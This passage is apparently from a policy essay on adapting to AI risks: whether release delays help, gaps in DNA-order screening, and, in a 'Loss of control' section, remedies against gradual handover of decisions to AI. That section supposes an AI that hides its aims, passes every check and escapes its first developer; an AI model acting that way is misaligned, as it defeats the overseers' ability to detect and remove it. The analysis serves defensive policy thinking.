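A delay helps only if people use it to prepare. If a government holds a model back for six months and nobody installs a patch or buys a mask, the same harm comes six months later, and people have gone without the model in the meantime. A restriction can even make preparation less likely if officials treat it as a solution.

Biology gives some reason to worry that the delay will be wasted. Toner believed the buffer for known pathogens had begun by early 2025, yet in late 2026 American rules on screening DNA orders still had gaps. Closing them would be one of the quicker biological defences. Governments could reduce that risk by announcing, with any restriction, who has to do what before it ends. A fixed end date would also stop a temporary measure from quietly becoming permanent, though it would pressure officials to release a model before anyone was ready.

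Even a government that works hard may run out of time. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats, economic upheaval and a geopolitical crisis all arrive within a few years. The formula treats each defence separately, but the same officials, engineers and laboratories would have to work on all of them. If one team has two 12-month jobs and can do only one at a time, it finishes the second 24 months after the first warning.

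### Loss of control

Adaptation is least promising against AI that escapes human control. Bernardi and colleagues still apply their framework to one version of this danger, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems to decide better. Laws could avoid the problem by limiting automation in high-stakes work until the systems have proved trustworthy. Requiring a person to approve certain decisions and protecting employees who report problems would defend against it. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI system from its position, much as competition authorities break up a company's harmful arrangements.

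These measures suit a gradual loss of control that people notice. The remedy works only if people can still remove the system, and an AI that hides its aims might pass every check until it is too late to remove it.

Defenders may also have less time to prepare for an AI system that escapes than for a terrorist who misuses one. A terrorist has to wait until a capability spreads, and that lag gives defenders extra time. But an AI system could escape from the first company that builds it, before any open-weight developer has caught up. In that case the lag gives defenders no extra time, and delaying publication doesn't help. They have only the warning before the model exists, plus any time developers add by building it later.
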